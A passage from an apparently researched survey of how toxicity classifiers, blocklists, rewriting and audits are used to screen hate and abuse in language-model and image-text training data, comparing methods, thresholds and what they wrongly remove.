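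Each passage gets five scores. Four cover bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, and the fifth covers violence and abuse. A passage scores 0 if it at most mentions a stereotype or a violent act neutrally, 1 if it implies a bias, 2 if it states one openly, and 3 if it promotes hatred or calls for violence. The annotators did not score a passage on slurs alone, because old texts use many words differently. In one set of historical newspapers, "bitch" always meant a female animal.

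Running Llama on everything would have been slow, so the researchers trained a small transformer called Celadon to predict the five scores. On one high-end graphics chip, Celadon scored 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, while Llama took 205 minutes. At those speeds, scoring Dolma's roughly 3.7 billion web pages on one chip would take about four months with Celadon and more than 14 years with Llama, if the pages were as long as these passages.

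Celadon's accuracy for disability was 98.5%, but nearly 98% of the training passages scored 0 in that category, so a program that always answered 0 would do about as well. On a measure that corrects for this imbalance, the five results were between 70% and 75%. All these figures measure agreement with Llama's labels, so they don't account for mistakes in those labels.

Arnett and colleagues add up a passage's five scores to decide what to do with it. A total of 3 or less needs no action, unless it comes from a single score of 3. That case and totals of 4 to 6 count as mild toxicity, and the passage stays in the dataset with a content warning that Llama writes. Llama rewrites passages that total 7 or more. The researchers wanted to be lenient because old texts are scarce and valuable. Oddly, though, a passage that promotes hatred of one ethnic group and calls for violence against it could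 count as mild and stay in the dataset, because it could score 3 for race, 3 for violence and 0 for the rest, a total of 6.

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) reused these labels for a Swiss open model but set a much stricter threshold, counting a passage as toxic if any of its five scores was above 0. Their classifiers cover nine languages, with Chinese in place of Latin. For Chinese, they added a separate set of comments labeled for sexuality-related toxicity.

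The Apertus classifier has two parts. XLM-RoBERTa, an existing multilingual transformer, converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A small network, trained separately for each language, then turns the embedding into a toxicity score. Because only the small network is trained, the classifier takes little compute to build. The developers removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language.

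This design relies on labels from old books, which may not suit the modern web. Arnett and colleagues built their dataset because classifiers trained on web text failed on historical text, and the reverse could easily happen. The labels also lean heavily towards violence. Of the passages used to train Celadon, 36% had a violence score above 0, compared with about 7% for race and origin, and Llama was very sensitive to any description of violent events. Since Apertus treats every score above 0 alike, its classifiers may detect accounts of wars and crimes at least as readily as hate speech.

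### Thresholds and human review

Ideally, a developer would have people label pages from across the range of scores, then choose a threshold with an acceptable balance of recall and precision. The open pipelines mostly choose their thresholds by more convenient methods.

When building Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues found that most sentences scored close to 0 or close to 1 for toxicity. They tested two very different thresholds by training a small model on the text each one left. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text. A threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1% to 34.9% and generally led to better results on tests of general ability. The researchers still chose 0.4, because the stricter threshold would have left them short of their target of three trillion tokens. They did not base the choice on how many toxic sentences each threshold missed.

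Apertus removes a fixed share of documents, which is simple to apply across languages but does not adjust for how much toxic text each language contains. If 2% of the documents are toxic, even a perfect classifier that removes the 5% it scores as most toxic will discard three harmless documents for every two toxic ones. If 10% are toxic, it will leave half of the toxic documents in.

*Granite Code Models* combined the distribution of word counts with manual inspection of files. People usually inspect files to check a filter's settings rather than to screen the data themselves. Soldaini and colleagues say that nobody could inspect all of a dataset as large as Dolma.

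Penedo and colleagues ran the domain blocklist on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million of them, or 0.73%. They then checked by hand every listed address that had matched more than 4,000 times. They found fewer than 100 domains listed by mistake, including blogging platforms and pop culture news sites, but these had thousands of pages each and accounted for a significant part of what the list removed. Correcting the list took little work, but this kind of check covers only pages that the filter flagged, so it cannot find hateful pages that the filter missed.

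### Sentence, page or whole site

The methods differ in what they score and in what they then delete. The invented page shows how much this matters.

| Method | What it scores | What it deletes | What happens to the mosque page |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | Web address | Page or whole site | It stays, as the newspaper is not on the list |
| C4 | Words | Page | It goes, because of one swearword |
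| Dolma | Sentences | Sentence | It loses the swearing and perhaps the three attacks |
| IBM HAP | Sentences | Page | It stays if the developer allows 10% of sentences to exceed the threshold |
| Apertus | Page | Page | It goes only if its score is in the top 5% for English |

Deleting single sentences preserves the most text, but it can remove context that the remaining text needs. If a reader replied to one of the attacks on Muslims, the reply would stay without the comment it answered. An article that quotes a slur to condemn it could lose the quotation but keep the condemnation. Scoring each sentence separately also misses an insult that builds up over several harmless-looking sentences.

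Scoring a whole page preserves that context but can miss short outbursts, because three hateful sentences among 40 may barely change the page's embedding. Filtering whole sites is the least precise option and works best where the site's purpose is hateful or pornographic. Soldaini and colleagues filtered Reddit posts by community, a unit between the page and the site. They excluded 26,123 communities, either because Reddit had banned them or because they carried a lot of adult content. This used decisions that moderators and users had already made.

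### Why quality filters do not do the same job

Developers also filter for quality, which is different from screening for toxicity. One common measure of quality is perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. Soldaini and colleagues first cleaned their web pages with a tool that calculates perplexity using a model trained on Wikipedia, so a low score means that a page reads like an encyclopedia. A carefully edited essay on racial hierarchy can therefore score better than a friendly chat full of slang. *Fietje* nevertheless mentions perplexity as one possible improvement on its word list.

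Other quality rules look for repeated lines, strange symbols or missing punctuation, which also have little to do with hate. Soldaini and colleagues compared which documents their filters flagged in samples of at least 20 million pages, and found little overlap between the toxicity filter and the quality rules. This suggests that quality rules miss most toxic text.

Apertus relies more on quality filtering than its description as a toxicity-filtered model suggests. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not run their toxicity classifier on FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Edu, two English web datasets, because they considered it enough that the datasets' makers had selected pages for educational value. These datasets supplied all the ordinary English web text in the first and last two of the five training stages, which together cover 8 of the larger model's 15 trillion tokens. The developers also applied no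 toxicity filter outside the 20 languages with the most data, out of more than 1,800.

Educational pages are probably less toxic than average. But a classifier for educational value is not designed to detect hate, so it may accept a hateful text written in the style of a textbook. Developers cannot know how many such pages got through without measuring.

### Keeping toxic text but changing its role

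Instead of deleting a document that a filter has flagged, a developer can down-weight it, so that training uses it less often or lets it affect the model less. In the worked example from the first section, the filter flagged 27,800 documents, of which 18,000 were toxic. Keeping a random tenth of the flagged documents would retain 980 harmless ones, but also 1,800 toxic ones, raising the residual rate from 0.2% to about 0.4%. Weights that fall gradually as the filter's score rises should do better if most false positives scored only just above the threshold.

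Tagging keeps the text in the training data at full weight and adds a marker of how toxic it is. The model learns what kind of text follows each marker, and the developer can later supply the marker for non-toxic text to steer its output. Arnett and colleagues report that Google tagged part of the training data for PaLM 2, a 2023 language model, with markers based on scores from a fixed version of Perspective. A model trained this way can learn to recognize hate speech without treating it as normal, but it may also learn to produce it on request, and mislabeled text teaches it the wrong association.

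Arnett and colleagues use content warnings, a wordier form of tagging. Llama generates each warning in the passage's own language, giving cultural, ethical, legal or moral reasons why the passage may be harmful. Llama's instructions do not include Celadon's scores, so its output may instead classify the passage as non-toxic, and this text also stays in the training data.

### Rewriting toxic passages

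Rewriting is meant to remove the abuse from a text while keeping its information. The most detailed recent attempt is by Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*. They started with a public dataset of hateful statements about various groups and instructed the 3-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5 to reword each one while preserving its meaning.

Instructions alone were not enough, so they added a second, smaller model and trained it on the hateful statements themselves. It serves as a guide to what a hateful writer would say next. A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a raw score and then favoring the tokens with high scores. At each step, the method compares the two models' predictions and calculates how far apart they are. If δ is that distance, the strength of the correction is

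α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)).

When the models agree completely, δ and α are both 0 and the main model's scores don't change. At δ = 1, α is about 0.41, and it approaches 1 as δ grows. The method then finds the tokens that the hateful model favors most strongly compared with the main model, and lowers each one's score in the main model by α times the size of its score in the hateful model. A larger α also affects more tokens. All other tokens keep their scores, which is meant to avoid the garbled text that cruder versions of the technique produce.

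Finally, the system generates several versions of each statement with different amounts of randomness and picks the one with the highest score. The score is the average of two numbers: one minus the version's toxicity, as rated by the classifier Detoxify, and the similarity between its embedding and that of the original. A version with a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.875, so it beats one with a toxicity of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.95, which scores 0.825.

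To test the rewritten statements, Shao and colleagues gave four existing models extra training on them. They then ran much the same test as Gehman and colleagues, with 25 continuations per prompt, but used prompts about minority groups and scored the continuations with Detoxify. The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation, for the kinds of hate covered in training. The last two columns show accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

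| Model | Toxic: original model | Toxic: best earlier method | Toxic: after rewriting | MMLU: original model | MMLU: after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% | 42% | 18% | 31.8% | 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% | 28% | 16% | 40.9% | 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% | 26% | 16% | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% | 29% | 13% | 39.3% | 35.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the fall for GPT2-XL as 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score of the best earlier methods, and the improvement over the untreated model is larger. Hate about disability, which the training statements did not cover, also fell, from 40% to 19% for GPT2-XL. The strongest competing method on several of the models was *UniDetox* (2025), which generates detoxifying texts that can be used to retrain any language model. It did slightly better than rewriting only for OPT-6.7B on disability.

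Most of the reduction came from the hateful guide model. When Shao and colleagues used only the instructions, GPT2-XL's toxic share fell only to 48%, and adding the guide brought it to 26%. Choosing among three versions then raised it slightly, to 28%, but kept the text closer in meaning to the original. The guide helped much less when a larger model did the rewriting, and a capable enough model may not need one. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) uses no specialized helper and reports that a sufficiently trained general-purpose model can detoxify text without one.

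As a side effect, the retrained models wrote more repetitively and less fluently. The perplexity of LLaMA2-7B's output, as measured by the untreated model, rose from 7.5 to 18.4. Falcon-7B lost four points on MMLU, more than a quarter of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Shao and colleagues describe the effect on such tests as negligible, which seems to understate Falcon's loss.

There are two further reasons for caution. Shao and colleagues used Detoxify both to help choose the rewritten statements and to evaluate the models trained on them, so any kind of hate that it misses could survive both steps. They also gave finished models a little extra training and did not test pretraining on rewritten web text. Gehman and colleagues had already made GPT-2 much less toxic with extra training on ordinary harmless documents. Shao and colleagues did not include that comparison, so it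 is unclear how much of the gain came from rewriting hateful statements and how much from training on any polite text.

Rewriting also doesn't work for every toxic text. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to rewrite toxic sentences, partly because it refused less often than the larger GPT-4o. It still refused some sentences, which the researchers dropped, noting that not every toxic text has a harmless version with the same meaning. When Arnett and colleagues gave Llama passages that expressed only a hateful belief, it wrote the opposite. The result may be good training data, but it doesn't preserve the original meaning. A faithful rewrite, however, can remove the insults and keep the claim that a group is inferior, and a classifier that reacts mainly to rude words would not flag it.

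Rewritten text also needs checking. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) found that a small fraction of its machine-rewritten dataset was still toxic.

### Images and post-training data

For image-text sets, developers can run a text classifier on the caption and an image classifier on the picture, and drop the pair if either score is too high. This finds pornographic pictures and slurs in captions, but misses pairs that are hateful only in combination, such as a photograph of a refugee family captioned "pests". Detecting those pairs requires a model that processes picture and caption together, which takes more computation for each of several billion pairs. Captions are also short, so a text classifier has little context to work with. In sets such as LAION-5B, which list the addresses of images, the picture at an address can change after someone has screened it.

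Post-training data is small enough for much more careful screening. At the speed that Arnett and colleagues measured, Llama could check a million short examples in about 34 hours on one chip. Post-training data also needs a different decision rule, because a filter that scores the whole conversation would discard abusive requests paired with good refusals, which teach a model to refuse. It makes more sense to score the model's reply separately from the user's message. Developers can also use the classifier during training. Jonker and Gomstyn describe using a HAP filter to supply the reward, so that the model learns to write answers that the filter scores as harmless. Training then also rewards any toxic answers that the filter misses.

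## Audits: how much toxic content training sets contain

Researchers measure how much toxic text a training set contains by running a detector over the set, or a sample of it, and counting what it flags. Audits of English web text have produced figures from 0.01% to more than 16% of documents. Much of that variation comes from the choice of detector, since two detectors can give figures hundreds of times apart for the same dataset.

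### Three detectors on one web crawl

Luccioni and Viviano ran three hate-speech detectors on their 5.8 million Common Crawl pages. DELIMIT, a transformer trained on Twitter and Reddit posts, flagged 5.24% of the pages. HateSonar, a simpler statistical model based on Davidson and colleagues' work, flagged 4.02%. A search for hate terms listed in the Hatebase database flagged 6.38%.

The search counted a page only if it contained at least three listed terms. Requiring one term would have raised the figure to 17.78%, and requiring ten would have cut it to 1.16%. The cutoff therefore affected the figure far more than the choice between the three detectors did.

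The three similar totals would be stronger evidence that about 5% of the web is hateful if the detectors had mostly flagged the same pages. Luccioni and Viviano plot the correlations between detectors but do not give the number of pages that all three flagged. They report that the term search agreed more with HateSonar than with DELIMIT, and that the methods found different instances of clear hate speech. Together, the three could have flagged anywhere from 6.38% of the sample, if their results overlapped as much as possible, to 15.64%, if they did not overlap at all.

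The researchers also read some of the flagged pages. The term search had found racial slurs, and HateSonar had also picked up debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories. Many of DELIMIT's pages were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. Luccioni and Viviano do not report what share of the flagged pages were hateful, so the real rate could be well below or above their figures.

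Their sample also shows that perplexity filtering does little to remove hate. They sorted the pages into three equal groups by perplexity, and DELIMIT flagged hate in 5.77% of the "high-quality" group and 5.66% of the "low-quality" one. The groups differed much more in sexual content, with three or more sexual terms appearing in 0.42% of the high-quality pages and 3.11% of the low-quality ones.

### One dataset, very different figures

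*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) measured toxic language in ten datasets using a classifier and a taxonomy of offensive terms. The table gives the percentage of documents each method flagged in six of those datasets.

| Dataset | Main content | Classifier | Term taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Web pages linked from Reddit | 16.47% | 13.8% |
| RedPajama | Web pages, books, code and papers | 10.3% | 7.88% |
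| The Pile | A mix of web and specialist sources | 8.27% | 7.67% |
| C4 | Filtered web pages | 5.75% | 0.01% |
| peS2o | Academic papers | 9.56% | 17.0% |
| LAION2B-en | Image captions | 1.09% | 0.89% |

C4's blocklist had already removed pages containing listed words, so a second word-based count was bound to find very little, whatever else the remaining pages contained. A classifier flagged 575 times as many pages as that count did.

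Academic papers had the highest rate on the term taxonomy, higher even than the pages that Reddit users had linked to. A plausible explanation is that many words that are offensive in a comment have ordinary uses in research. Length also matters, since a long paper is more likely to contain a listed term than a one-line caption.

### Pages that discuss hate and pages that promote it

None of these counts reliably separates a racist page from a history of racism. Mendu and colleagues try to make this distinction by labelling pages "topical" or "toxic" for five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activity, and self-inflicted harm. For example, an encyclopedia's history of riots in the United States is topical for hate and violence, while a page that promotes ethnic hatred or endorses terrorism is toxic.

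The three million pages that GPT-4o labeled came in equal parts from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb.

| Dataset | Promotes hate or violence | Discusses hate or violence | Toxic for any of the five harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% | 3.9% |

Hate and violence make up a small part of the toxic content. More than half of Common Crawl's toxic pages are sexual, and the largest category in FineWeb is self-inflicted harm, mostly extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts. The 4.1% figure is about twenty times the rate of hate speech.

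The two cleaned datasets have a slightly higher rate of hateful pages than the raw crawl, probably because cleaning also removes harmless pages. Mendu and colleagues found more shopping sites, which quality filters discard, and less news and writing about society in Common Crawl than in the cleaned datasets. Removing shopping pages raises the share of everything that remains, so the hateful share can rise even if a filter has removed some hateful pages.

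In C4, pages that discuss hate or violence outnumber pages that promote it by about nine to one. If a filter flagged both kinds at the same rate, about 90% of the pages it removed would be news, history and other discussion.

GPT-4o's labels for hate are also less reliable than its labels for sexual content. Measured against the experts' labels on the 491 test pages, its precision and recall were 0.73 and 0.61 for hate and violence, compared with 0.89 and 0.87 for sexual content. Hate was much more common in the test pages than on the web, with 43 of the 491 promoting hate or violence. On Common Crawl, wrongly flagging one harmless page in a thousand would account for half of the 0.2%.

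HarmFormer, the filter that Mendu and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's labels, is a transformer with 149 million parameters. It processes up to 1,024 tokens of a page and has five outputs, one for each harm, that classify the page as safe, topical or toxic. Its F1 score against GPT-4o's labels was 0.85 for toxic pages overall, 0.91 for sexual content and only 0.51 for hate and violence. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Recall for hate and violence was 0.44, so HarmFormer missed more than half of the pages that GPT-4o had labeled as promoting either.

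HarmFormer had an F1 score of 0.73 on a separate public set of 1,680 short texts from OpenAI, compared with 0.66 for Perspective and 0.80 for GPT-4o. That test combined sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm into one category, so it doesn't show whether HarmFormer is any better at detecting hate in short texts.

### Whether bigger datasets contain a larger share of hate

Birhane and colleagues examined whether the share of hateful captions rises as developers collect more data. They compared LAION-400M, which has about 400 million image-caption pairs, with LAION-2B-en, the 2.3 billion English-language pairs in LAION-5B. They sampled 100,000 captions from each file in both datasets, which gave them 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M's 32 files and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en's 128 files.

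They ran pysentimiento on every caption to get its hateful, targeted and aggressive scores, and defined a Hate Content Rate for any threshold P:

Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions that score above P) / (captions sampled).

The main version counts a caption if any of its three scores is above 0.5. The rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en. At the second rate, the whole of LAION-2B-en would contain about eight million such captions.

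This is a relative increase of about 15%, although the paper's abstract gives "nearly 12%". The lower figure is a cautious estimate because it compares the top of the smaller set's 95% confidence interval (0.304%) with the bottom of the larger set's (0.341%). It accounts for sampling uncertainty but not for the detector's mistakes.

Those mistakes may be common. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and longer version of the audit, lists five sample captions with their scores, all high enough to count at a threshold of 0.5. Two describe violent or coercive pornography, and one is the headline about Biden and illegal immigrants. The other two, a T-shirt slogan beginning "shut up and be a don" and a joking plea to tell a man to "BURN these pants!!", are not hateful, though five captions are too few to estimate precision.

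LAION-2B-en has a higher rate than the other dataset at every threshold, for each of the three scores. Both rates fall considerably as the threshold rises. Counting only the hateful score, they reach about 0.7% for LAION-2B-en and 0.6% for the other dataset at the low end of the threshold range, roughly double the rates at 0.5. For the aggressive score, they never exceed about 0.04% and 0.03%.

The difference between LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en is too large to be a sampling accident. The rates for individual files ranged from 0.26% to 0.33% in LAION-400M and from 0.297% to 0.382% in LAION-2B-en, and a statistical test on the files showed a very clear difference. But the files are random slices of the two datasets, so measuring 160 of them gives a precise rate for each dataset but still compares only two dataset sizes.

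Showing that size caused the increase is harder. The comparison holds the original source (Common Crawl), language, detector and sampling method constant, but size alone cannot change a percentage, because a random fifth of a dataset has about the same share of hateful captions as the whole. Something about the selection must have changed as the dataset grew.

LAION filtered pairs of pictures and captions with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text fit together. For the larger set, LAION lowered the minimum score from 0.3 to 0.28, which let in pairs that would have been excluded from the smaller set. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible cause, and also suggest that the larger set may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl.

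The dataset's files list a similarity score for each pair, so researchers could test the filter explanation by dropping the pairs below 0.3 from LAION-2B-en and measuring again. If the gap disappeared, the looser filter would explain it. Developers often loosen their standards to get more data, so the audit is still a useful warning. But a comparison of two datasets with different filters is not enough to support Birhane and colleagues' claim that "scale exacerbates hateful content".

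### Pictures and captions

LAION also supplies a score for how likely each picture is to be unsafe for work, and recommends removing pictures that score 0.5 or more. Birhane and colleagues found that this removes only part of the hateful text. Among the pictures that passed, 0.24% of captions had a hateful score above 0.5, compared with about 6% among those that failed. The correlation between the picture's score and the caption's hateful score was 0.23. Some inoffensive pictures had captions about sexual violence against women.

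Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, checked the images and captions in the 558,000 pairs used to pretrain LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. LlavaGuard, a model that checks images against a safety policy, flagged 7,600 images. The researchers then had the language model Command R+ review LlavaGuard's written explanations, which reduced the number to 7,111. They also flagged 892 captions that Toxic-BERT, one of the Detoxify classifiers, rated toxic with more than 80% confidence.

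They removed 7,531 pairs, 1.3% of the dataset. The totals imply that 472 pairs had both a flagged picture and a flagged caption. The other 420 flagged captions came with pictures that had passed, so filtering pictures alone would have missed nearly half of the toxic captions.

The 7,531 pairs are not all hateful, since LlavaGuard's policy has nine categories, including hate, nudity, weapons, animal cruelty and disasters. Kanjula and colleagues left human review of the removals to future work, so nobody knows how many of the removed pictures were harmless or how many toxic ones remain.

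Replacing the captions is another option. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) replaced the original captions of web images with machine-written descriptions and ran Detoxify on both. At a threshold of 0.2, Detoxify flagged 0.75% of the original captions and 0.13% of the new ones. The test covered only the text, so the images could still be offensive even if their descriptions are not.

### Languages other than English

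Audits of other languages are much more limited. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a search index of the German, French, Italian and Swiss German web text that the SwissAI project, later the developer of Apertus, had filtered for training. The index covers all 1.5 terabytes rather than a sample. They searched it for slurs and curses from the Weaponized Word dictionary, using 53 terms for German, 75 for French and 24 for Italian.

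Phrase searches found an average of about 7,600 matches each in German and in French, and 5,900 in Italian. These figures don't show what share of pages matched, because one page can match several terms and the researchers do not report how many different pages matched. The true numbers may be much higher, because Elasticsearch, the search software, stops counting at 10,000 matches by default and the averages are close to that limit.

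A match also may not be toxic. The top results for "halt die Fresse", a rude German way of saying "shut up", included a translation page, a humor wiki and a mug with the phrase on it, none of which attacks a group. The index is more useful for finding particular passages than for measuring how much hate the data contains.

A newer set of labels could make it possible to estimate rates in more languages. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to label three billion documents in English and 14 other European languages, and published the labels. Each document gets one of five safety labels, from "safe" to "illegal". The "harmful" label covers hate speech as well as material that promotes self-harm or dangerous activities, so a count of harmful documents would set only a rough upper limit on hate speech.

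The labels also need checking before anyone uses them this way. Idahl and colleagues tested their model on 3,000 documents against labels from Google's Gemini 3 Pro rather than from people, and warn that the two may share biases. The commercial models that produced the training labels sometimes refused to label problematic documents, and people had to label a small number by hand. Toxic text is therefore among the hardest material to get machine labels for.

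### Closed datasets and effects on models

All of these audits used data that anyone can download. For closed datasets, outsiders depend on what the developer reports. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reports that it ran a version of HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier, on the English part of its pretraining data. The classifier gave about 0.2% of documents a score of 0.5 or more. Meta left them in because it thought this would help the model generalize.

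The 0.2% cannot be compared with the 4% to 6% that Luccioni and Viviano found, because the detectors are too different. Outsiders could run a similar classifier on Common Crawl, but they cannot run DELIMIT on Meta's data or read the flagged documents to see what kind of text Meta decided to keep.

An audit of a dataset also doesn't show what a model learned from it. Mendu and colleagues tested models separately, with the HAVOC benchmark. They took 10,376 snippets from their labeled web pages and cut each one at a point likely to lead to a toxic continuation. Six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families continued the openings, and GPT-4o labeled each opening together with its continuation. On average, 26.8% of these combined texts were toxic for at least one of the five harms.

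That figure depends heavily on the openings. When the opening was already toxic, the combined text was toxic 76% of the time, but this says little about the models because the opening alone could make the text count as toxic. The averages imply that about 23% of the openings were toxic and that these produced nearly two-thirds of the toxic results. The 12% rate for safe and topical openings is more informative. For hate and violence alone, it was 7%. Mendu and colleagues did not train any models on filtered data, so HAVOC does not measure how much removing the toxic pages would lower these rates.

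Birhane and colleagues came closer to linking data and behavior by comparing two CLIP models with the same design, one trained on each LAION dataset. Each model matched 597 portraits to one of eight labels: "human being", four animal labels and three about crime. The model trained on the smaller dataset chose "human being" for 18.6% of the portraits, and the one trained on the larger dataset for 9.4%. With the larger dataset, the share of Black men labeled "criminal" rose from 14.0% to 77.4%, and the share of Black women from 21.2% to 41.3%.

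These disturbing results are hard to attribute to hateful captions, whose share rose by only 0.046 percentage points. The larger dataset also had more than five times as many pairs and a looser filter, and the comparison included only one model for each dataset. A third model, which OpenAI had trained on its own 400 million pairs, classified 13.4% of the portraits as "human being", so models can differ even when their datasets are about the same size. To isolate the effect of toxic text, researchers have to train models on datasets that differ only in how much toxic text they contain.

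## Tests of filters: what they remove by mistake and whose text is lost

Some researchers run filters over ordinary web text and check what gets removed, often to test the argument that filtering harms the groups it is meant to protect. According to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), filters disproportionately remove text by or about minorities, which can leave models worse at understanding minority dialects.

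That argument combines several claims that need separate evidence. A filter that deletes a news report on a gay couple's wedding removes text about gay people, whoever wrote it, while one that deletes a gay man's gardening blog for its swearing removes text by a gay person, even if he never mentions being gay. Neither loss proves that a model will get worse at anything, and researchers can find that out only by testing models.

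### Seven filters on the same web pages

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) measured the mentions of people that filters remove. They took five samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot, each with about 103,000 English documents, and used a program to find people's names. They matched the names to Wikipedia pages and then to a database of 10.8 million people that records gender and origin. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonized countries and for minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

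They then ran seven filters on the text around these names. Two were word lists, the C4 blocklist and a set of hate terms from Hatebase that Davidson and colleagues had refined. Three were toxicity classifiers: Perspective, Dolma's fastText model and profanity-check, a free tool that the makers of the Pile used. The other two were quality filters, which keep documents that resemble either Wikipedia or the pages that Reddit users link to. The table shows the average number of mentions in a sample and the share that each filter removed.

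| | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering | 22,185 | 85,276 | 5,292 | 15,272 |
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase terms | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality: like Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
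| Quality: like Reddit-linked pages | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The C4 list removed mentions of Western women at almost twice the rate for Western men. The classifiers removed under 1% of mentions in every group, but fastText removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men, and profanity-check at four times. For Perspective, the gap between Western women and men was about four mentions per sample. The C4 list removed a smaller share of mentions of post-colonial people than of Westerners, so the table doesn't show a general pattern against both women and post-colonial people.

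These losses hardly change how often women appear. Women account for 21.5% of mentions in the unfiltered samples, and the C4 list lowers that share to 21.2%. The filter that favors Reddit-linked pages raises it to 24.7%, because it removes far more text and affects mentions of men more.

Women's higher removal rates could come from poor filtering, or from the large amount of degrading sexual text about women on the web, in which case even a perfect filter would remove a larger share of women's mentions than men's. Among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. The men's occupations hardly changed. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text is not necessarily bad. They did not have people label the removed sentences, so their removal rates are not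 error rates.

But the word lists made some mistakes. The five most frequent matches for the Hatebase terms included "married to", and those for the C4 list included "dick", which is also a man's first name. Some sentences containing "dick" may only have named a politician or an actor, which would inflate the men's removal rate and make the gap look smaller than it is.

The classifiers often flagged different sentences for removal. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Perspective only 459. Profanity-check flagged 90% of Perspective's sentences but only 35.8% of fastText's, or about 950. A developer who switched between fastText and profanity-check would remove a similar number of sentences, but most of them would be different.

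The quality filters kept most of the sentences that a word list or classifier had flagged as toxic. The Reddit-based filter kept 69.3% of them, compared with 55% of all sentences. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 90.5%, according to the paper's table (its text gives 93.5%), compared with 85% of all sentences. Both filters therefore slightly raised the share of flagged sentences in the remaining text.

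### Text about gay, lesbian and transgender people

The best-known evidence on mistaken removals comes from *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), which compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the remaining 69% may have been harmful, since the list also contains slurs, but a filter against offensive text should not remove whole groups of medical pages.

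The researchers also searched for 22 kinds of identity terms. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", were more strongly associated with removal than words for race or ethnicity. In a sample that the researchers read, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the removed documents in this sample were therefore the kind the list was meant to catch, but the share removed by mistake is still large.

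Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, extended the test of named people to words for gender and nationality. They examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Of these, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people (those who are not transgender), as well as 61.4% of those about women and 47.3% of those about men. Dolma's classifier showed little difference between the groups, flagging 20.5% for transgender and 23.0% for cisgender people, and 25.5% for women and 23.5% for men.

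These percentages cover only sentences that some filter had already flagged, so they don't give the chance that a filter will remove an ordinary sentence about a transgender person. A group can also have a high rate for one filter because the other three seldom flag text about it. The Hatebase terms flagged a smaller share for transgender people than for cisgender people, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that all the filters over-flag marginalized groups. In the most extreme result, the C4 list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central America and Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%, a gap that may reflect a batch of very similar pages.

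Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. They would have kept, for example, a remark about examining warts that Dolma's classifier had flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed with guardrails (models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harm), so 88.5% is not the filters' normal error rate. The students also considered what removing a sentence would lose, not only whether it was toxic. They recommended keeping one advertisement for "call girls" so that sex workers would remain visible in the data.

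The filters also missed toxic text. Of the test sentences that none of the four filters flagged, one guardrail labeled 2,948 (about 1.1%) as toxic or demeaning. The guardrail is itself a model, so some of its labels are presumably wrong.

### Whose writing disappears

To estimate whose text a filter removes, researchers have to guess who wrote each page. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* used a program that estimates how closely a text matches the English of areas with different racial and ethnic populations. The program was trained on 60 million tweets with known locations. C4's blocklist removed 42% of the documents that the program classed as African American English, 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English.

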